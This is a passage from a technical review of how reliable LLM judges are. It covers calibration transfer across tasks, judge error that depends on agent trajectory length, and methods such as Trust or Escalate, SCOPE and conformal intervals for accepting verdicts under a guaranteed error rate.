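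Gozel concludes that a judge's own attempts predict where commit-first judging is safe, but the evidence is only suggestive. The other two tasks produced no such errors, so the conclusion rests on the three combinations in the table. Three attempts are also very few, since a judge that succeeds half the time would get all three right one time in eight. Opus solved the interval task in only one of its three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked there in both runs. Where Gozel recorded the solution Opus had committed to, it happened to be correct.

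The test costs only about 18 pence for both judges. It requires an answer key or a set of tests for each task, but not a label for each answer. A team could use it to find which tasks need more review, but not which answers to the same task are wrong.

### Using a predictor on a new task

A team would get more from its labels if a predictor fitted on one task also worked on others, but VERDI's results on this are mixed. A predictor fitted to Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.86 on other Indeed items, 0.63 on the Wikipedia claims and 0.52 on the news summaries. One fitted to the Wikipedia claims reached 0.76 on Indeed's data and 0.62 on the summaries. Changing the judge mattered less. A predictor fitted to GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 on the reasoning of three Qwen models.

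Afrin and Shihab tested transfer on a larger scale with the simplest kind of predictor, which converts the judge's confidence into a probability. They used eight task types, including mathematics, coding, summaries and factual questions, with 40 items each. For every ordered pair of tasks, they fitted the predictor to 24 items from one and tested it on 24 items from the other. With 13 judges and two models writing the answers, this gave 1,176 transfers.

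The table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. Their average Brier score without any conversion was 0.414. A transfer was harmful if it made the Brier score worse.

| Conversion | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
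| Isotonic regression | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target task were more useful than 24 from another task, or even labels from all seven other tasks. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because one of its two parameters shifts all the probabilities towards the accuracy on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the curve was almost flat, so nearly every item got a probability close to that accuracy. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards or away from 50%, so it carries over less from the old task.

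Platt scaling fitted on a different task worked even worse for stronger judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers. These judges' probabilities were better to begin with, so a wrong correction could do more damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task still improved the results for all of these judges.

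Afrin and Shihab prove with a small example that comparing the share of correct answers on the old and new tasks can fail completely to reveal a bad transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. Both figures are accurate on the old task and on one new task. On a second new task, 75% of the answers rated 25% are correct, but only 25% of those rated 75% are. Half the answers are correct on each of the three tasks, so the accuracy gap is zero for both new tasks, but the average calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

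The gap was also a weak signal in the real data. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. The judge's raw Brier score on 16 labelled items from the new task predicted the error after conversion more reliably, and it needs no more labels than measuring the gap.

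The individual transfers are noisy, but labels from the new task were still better with the second answer-writing model. With that model, temperature scaling with 16 such labels did harm in only 5% of transfers.

### Judge errors that depend on an agent's trajectory

A judge's error rates can also change within a single benchmark. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study judges that read an agent's trajectory, the record of its actions and their results. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. On the shortest third of trajectories, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful ones, but on the longest third they recognised only 18% to 48%. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length itself causes the drop.

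This matters when a team measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct every agent's score. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of successes and 90% of failures on average. Suppose also that two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, but one produces short trajectories and the other long ones.

| | Short trajectories | Long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Successes the judge recognises | 85% | 40% |
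| Failures the judge recognises | 90% | 90% |
| Share the judge marks as successful | 55% | 28% |
| Success rate after the standard correction | 64% | 26% |

If θ is an agent's true success rate, and the judge recognises shares *s* of successes and *t* of failures for that agent but *s*₀ and *t*₀ on the calibration set, the corrected rate is off by

[θ(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1).

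For the second agent, this is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.8) / 0.7, or −34 points. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with four agents, the standard correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

Learning the error rate for each kind of trajectory would fix this in principle, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's trajectories fell into combinations with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the estimated success rates were still off by an average of 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories, and using those labels to correct predictions from the judge's verdicts, reduced the average error to about 2 points. They don't give the number of trajectories, so the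 12% can't be compared directly with the 600 or 4,800 labels.

### The labels a predictor needs

The probe used 4,000 labelled verdicts and the ranker about 3,000 per dataset. VERDI used only a few hundred per criterion, but it failed on overpromising, where 19 errors were too few to learn from. If a judge is right 95% of the time, even 4,000 randomly sampled verdicts contain only about 200 errors.

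A rough calculation shows how long a trained predictor must be used before it makes up for the reviews spent on training it. In the earlier example, with a 20% error rate and a 10% review budget, 100 reviews found 31 errors at an AUROC of 0.60 and 45 at 0.70, which is about the improvement Jin and colleagues achieved. Labeling 3,000 randomly chosen live verdicts for training would find 600 errors, while spending those reviews on verdicts flagged by the existing signal would find 930. At 14 extra errors per 100 reviews, the predictor would need about 2,400 further reviews to make up the difference of 330. With a 10% review budget, that means 24,000 verdicts, not counting the extra judge calls.

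During that time, the judge, the prompt and the mix of items have to stay much the same. Radharapu and colleagues warn that retraining a judge may make its probe obsolete, and a new type of customer or agent could do the same to any of these predictors. The training labels also have to include confident verdicts. If a team trains only on the items its old signal flagged, the predictor gets no examples of confident errors like the one on reply 2. A learned predictor therefore needs a steady supply of labelled errors from the setting where the team will use it, even though it was meant to save the team that labelling.

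## Accepting only verdicts that meet a guaranteed error rate

A team can also use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept without checking. In selective judging, the team sets the error rate it will tolerate among accepted verdicts, then uses a set of labelled items, the calibration set, to find a confidence threshold that meets it. Verdicts below the threshold go to a stronger judge or a person. With the right statistical test, the error limit is guaranteed even if the confidence signal is poor, but a poor signal reduces coverage, the share of verdicts the team can accept.

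### Finding a threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, aim for

P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ is the threshold, α is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a bad threshold.

A team can't simply pick a threshold at which the observed error rate is below α, because that could be luck. Jung and colleagues instead use an upper bound. If a threshold accepts *n* labelled verdicts and *k* of them are wrong, the bound is the highest error rate *R* at which *k* or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

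R⁺ = max{*R* : P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ}.

If α and δ are both 10%, a threshold must accept at least 22 labelled verdicts to pass, even if all of them are correct, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

In fixed-sequence testing, the team starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first one that fails. Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes. Because the order is fixed, the team can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

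The table shows the results of the test for a judge that got 100 of 500 labelled verdicts wrong. It compares two confidence signals, using the same bell curves as the review-budget example.

| Most confident verdicts accepted | Errors, AUROC 0.80 | Upper bound | Errors, AUROC 0.60 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.6% | 6 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 6.6% | 13 | 18% |
| 200 | 10 | 7.6% | 29 | 18% |
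| 280 | 21 | 9.9% | 45 | 19% |
| 300 | 24 | 10.4% | 49 | 19% |

From the same set of verdicts by the same judge, the team can accept 280 (56% coverage) with the better signal but none with the weaker one, because the first test fails.

More labels would bring the bounds closer to the true error rates. With unlimited labels, coverage would be as follows.

| AUROC | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at 5% error |
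|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% | Almost none |
| 0.7 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 68% |
| 1 | 89% | 84% |

Many of the AUROCs reported for judges are between 0.55 and 0.75, and in that range few verdicts can be accepted under a 5% error limit. In the short-answer grading study, for example, at most about a fifth of the grades qualified.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung and colleagues get their confidence signal from simulated annotators, the method that Jin and colleagues later trained a ranker on. They average the judge's probabilities over *N* prompts, each with one annotator's examples:

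confidence = maxᵥ (1/*N*) Σⱼ P(*v* given the item and annotator *j*'s examples).

With five annotators and five examples each, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC on AlpacaEval from 0.64 for token probability to 0.72, and Mistral-7B's from 0.46 to 0.63. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.71, so most of its improvement came from averaging over several prompts with examples rather than from imitating real annotators.

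The cascade has three judges.

1. Mistral-7B judges every item, and the system accepts its verdicts above a threshold.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo judges the remaining items in the same way.
3. GPT-4 Turbo judges what is left. Items on which it is also unsure get no verdict.

The team sets each judge's threshold using the labelled items that the earlier judges did not accept, and gives each test a δ/3 chance of failing. The chance that any of the three tests fails is then at most δ. If none fails, the overall error rate is at most α, because it is a weighted average of three error rates that are each at most α.

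Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ at 10% and about 400 to 500 calibration labels.

| Dataset | Target agreement with humans | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers, ties allowed) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on only about 78% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of Auto-J pairs when it judged all of them. The upper bound matters too. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo alone on the summaries and picked the loosest threshold whose observed error rate, rather than its upper bound, was low enough, coverage was similar at 57.7%, but fewer than half of the runs met the target.

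On Chatbot Arena, the cascade with one prompt per judge cost 0.66 times as much as running GPT-4 Turbo once on every item, and it covered 60.9% of the items. The full version, with five prompts per judge, cost 2.85 times as much as the GPT-4 Turbo run and raised coverage by only 2.3 percentage points.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about current models, but the test works with any judge. Stronger models would probably agree with people more often, but escalation added little accuracy in the rubric cascades when the judges shared their errors.

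Some of the rejected items may have no clear answer. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human labels per item, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority label on accepted items and 82% on rejected ones. If a rejected item is sent to only one person, that person's label may therefore reflect only one side of a disagreement.

### A cheaper signal and a looser test

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both the signal and the test. The judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If *p* is the average probability that response A is better, the uncertainty is the entropy of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is highest when *p* is 0.5. A judge that strongly prefers whichever response comes first gets an average near 0.5, and therefore high uncertainty. This takes only two calls, but the judge has to expose its token probabilities.

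The test picks the loosest threshold at which

errors among accepted verdicts ≤ α × (number accepted) − 1.

In the worked example, the 300 most confident verdicts contain 24 errors. This rule allows 29, so they pass, whereas Jung and colleagues' test stopped at 280 verdicts. The looser rule gives a weaker guarantee, since it is meant to keep the error rate below α only on average over many calibration sets, not for the particular set a team has. With a judge trained for comparisons, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Some of that variation is noise in the test data, but a single team could easily end up above 10%.

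If the uncertainty signal is useless, the rule doesn't guarantee even the average error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items regardless of its uncertainty. Its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the rule will then accept some verdicts with an error rate of 20%, twice the limit. The proof fails here because calibration items are no longer interchangeable with new ones once the team has picked the threshold to suit them. Jung and colleagues' test would need at least 22 correct verdicts in a row before accepting any. That happens 0.7% of the time, well within the 10% failure chance that their guarantee allows.

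In the experiments, average error stayed below 10% for all four main judges on all three main datasets. Coverage varied widely.

| Dataset | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59% to 98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43% to 58% |
| MT-Bench | 25% to 54% |
| JudgeBench (two of the judges) | 2% and 11% |

On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B was only slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (77% against 74%), but its uncertainty predicted its errors better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69) and its coverage was twice as high (50% against 25%). With a 5% error limit, coverage on MT-Bench ranged from about 2% for the smallest of the four judges to about 7% for the largest.

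Badshah and colleagues also report higher coverage than Trust or Escalate, which reached 17% to 23% on MT-Bench. The comparison is not quite fair, because they gave Trust or Escalate a count of votes from five simulated annotators, which has only three possible values, instead of the averaged probabilities that Jung and colleagues used. Trust or Escalate also had to meet a stricter guarantee.

### Searching the web before abstaining

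A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact, so Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let it look the fact up. The judge first decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. If its uncertainty is too high, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. The system then uses a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new verdict, and sends the remaining items to a person.

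With an error limit of 20%, this raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on HotpotQA from 5% to 74%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, but their control experiment suggests that much of the gain came from something else. When they used the second prompt without search results, coverage was 57%. At a 10% limit, coverage was higher without search results (9%) than with them (4%).

In a separate test, Badshah and colleagues isolated the effect of the signal by keeping the judge, data and error limit the same. They replaced the entropy of the verdict with an estimate from a small add-on model trained to predict whether the verdict is right. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 4% to 44% at a 10% limit. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, it rose from 0% to 71% at a 5% limit. Observed error stayed within the limit with both signals. With entropy, coverage at a 5% limit ranged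 from 0% to 21% across all judges and datasets.

The headline coverage figures don't carry the full guarantee. The proof covers one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage. Correcting for that search cut coverage at a 20% error limit from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, and observed error was within the limit without it. Testing the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, as in Trust or Escalate, would make this correction unnecessary.

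The labels in the main experiments also came from another language model, which compared each answer with the reference answers. On Natural Questions with a 15% error limit, Qwen3-14B had 56% coverage with these labels and 0% when an answer had to match a reference exactly to count as correct. The guarantee limits disagreement with whichever labels the team chose.

### Intervals for numerical ratings

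For a numerical score, a team can ask for a range that contains the human rating 90% of the time. Sheng and colleagues used a family of methods called conformal prediction. The simplest form takes the judge's absolute errors on *n* labelled items and finds the error *q* ranked ⌈0.9(*n* + 1)⌉ from the smallest. The interval for a new score *J* then runs from *J* − *q* to *J* + *q*. This works if the new item comes from the same source as the labelled ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 errors.

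For the ten support replies, the rank is 10, so *q* is the largest error, which is 7 points for the reply with the impossible delivery promise. A new reply with a score of 5 would get an interval that covers the whole scale from 1 to 10. Without the delivery promise reply, *q* would be 3.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine methods that use the judge's token probabilities, so the interval can be wider for some items than for others. The table shows the narrowest average interval that reached 90% coverage with GPT-4o mini as the judge, meaning that at least 90% of the intervals contained the human rating. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so an interval of width 4 would exclude nothing.

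| What the judge rated | Width in points |
|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 0.68 |
| Fluency of summaries | 0.90 |
| Relevance of summaries | 1.91 |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.62 |
| Reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another | 1.71 |
| Reasoning about numbers in a text | 2.52 |
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 3.09 |
| Common-sense reasoning about a text | 3.13 |

These widths are somewhat narrower than a team should expect, because the best method was picked after the results were known. Some other methods gave widths near 3.9 on the reasoning tasks, which had only about 100 labelled items for calibration.

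The judge's score can be far off even when the interval is narrow. For fluency, the raw score was off by an average of 1.98 points, more than twice the width of the interval. The method had learned from the labels where human ratings usually fall and moved the interval there. Using the middle of the interval instead of the raw score cut the average error to 0.49 points, but the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.33. Most of the improvement came from correcting how high or low the judge scored overall.

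The 90% rate applies to all items together, and the rate among items with narrow intervals could be lower. A team that wants to accept only the scores with narrow intervals would have to test that group separately, as with any other threshold.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. Suppose the online shop accepts 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are about delivery dates. If the judge is wrong on 60 of those and on 36 of the other 900, the overall error rate is 9.6%, which meets a 10% limit even though most of the delivery verdicts are wrong. The shop could calibrate delivery questions separately, but it would need enough labels for that group alone. Serious and trivial errors also count equally toward the error rate.

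The guarantee applies only to data like the calibration set. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench and used it on the harder Chatbot Arena, the system accepted 98% of verdicts, and 20% of those were wrong, twice the limit. The earlier attempts to reuse a calibration on another task failed in a similar way. Smaller changes in the data can be harmless. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, over 90% of runs still met the target. In the web-search study, repeating the searches three months later changed most of the top results, but the error rate stayed within the limit.

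Random mistakes in the calibration labels make selective judging more cautious. Flipping 5% of the labels cut SCOPE's coverage for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench from 55% to 15%, while the true error rate fell to about 5%. Mistakes that the labels share with the judge make it less cautious, because the test counts those verdicts as correct. SCOPE's experiments left out every pair that people had rated as a tie, which a team can't do with new items because it doesn't know which ones people would call ties.

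Even when all these conditions hold, nobody knows which accepted verdicts are wrong. With a 10% limit, up to 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts may be errors, all of which the judge made with high confidence.

Errors that a judge makes with full confidence can limit any threshold. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Both authors work for a company that sells claim verification, and they released their data and code. Jev was wrong on 100 claims, and for 10 of those its probability, rounded to two decimals, was 0 or 1. Raising the threshold can't exclude these 10, because their confidence is already at the maximum.

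Jev's probability separated supported claims from unsupported ones well, with an AUROC of 0.87. Its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.72, and only the second figure matters for deciding which verdicts to accept. At the strictest threshold that Do Rosario and Atef tried, Jev kept 174 verdicts. Based on the published rates, about 15 of these were wrong, mostly supported claims that Jev rejected. Jung and colleagues' test would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 12%, so this threshold would fail even a 10% limit.

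Do Rosario and Atef chose their cascade's threshold to maximise accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee an error rate. The cascade sent about 30% of claims to GPT-6 Astra and cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for sending every claim to Astra. Its accuracy, averaged over both kinds of claim and all the datasets, was 74.1%, against 73.8% for Astra, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But it approved 19% of the unsupported claims, while Astra approved 14%. A cascade that sent a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost about the same, and its accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. Escalation had limited room to help because Astra was also wrong on 66 of Jev's 100 errors.
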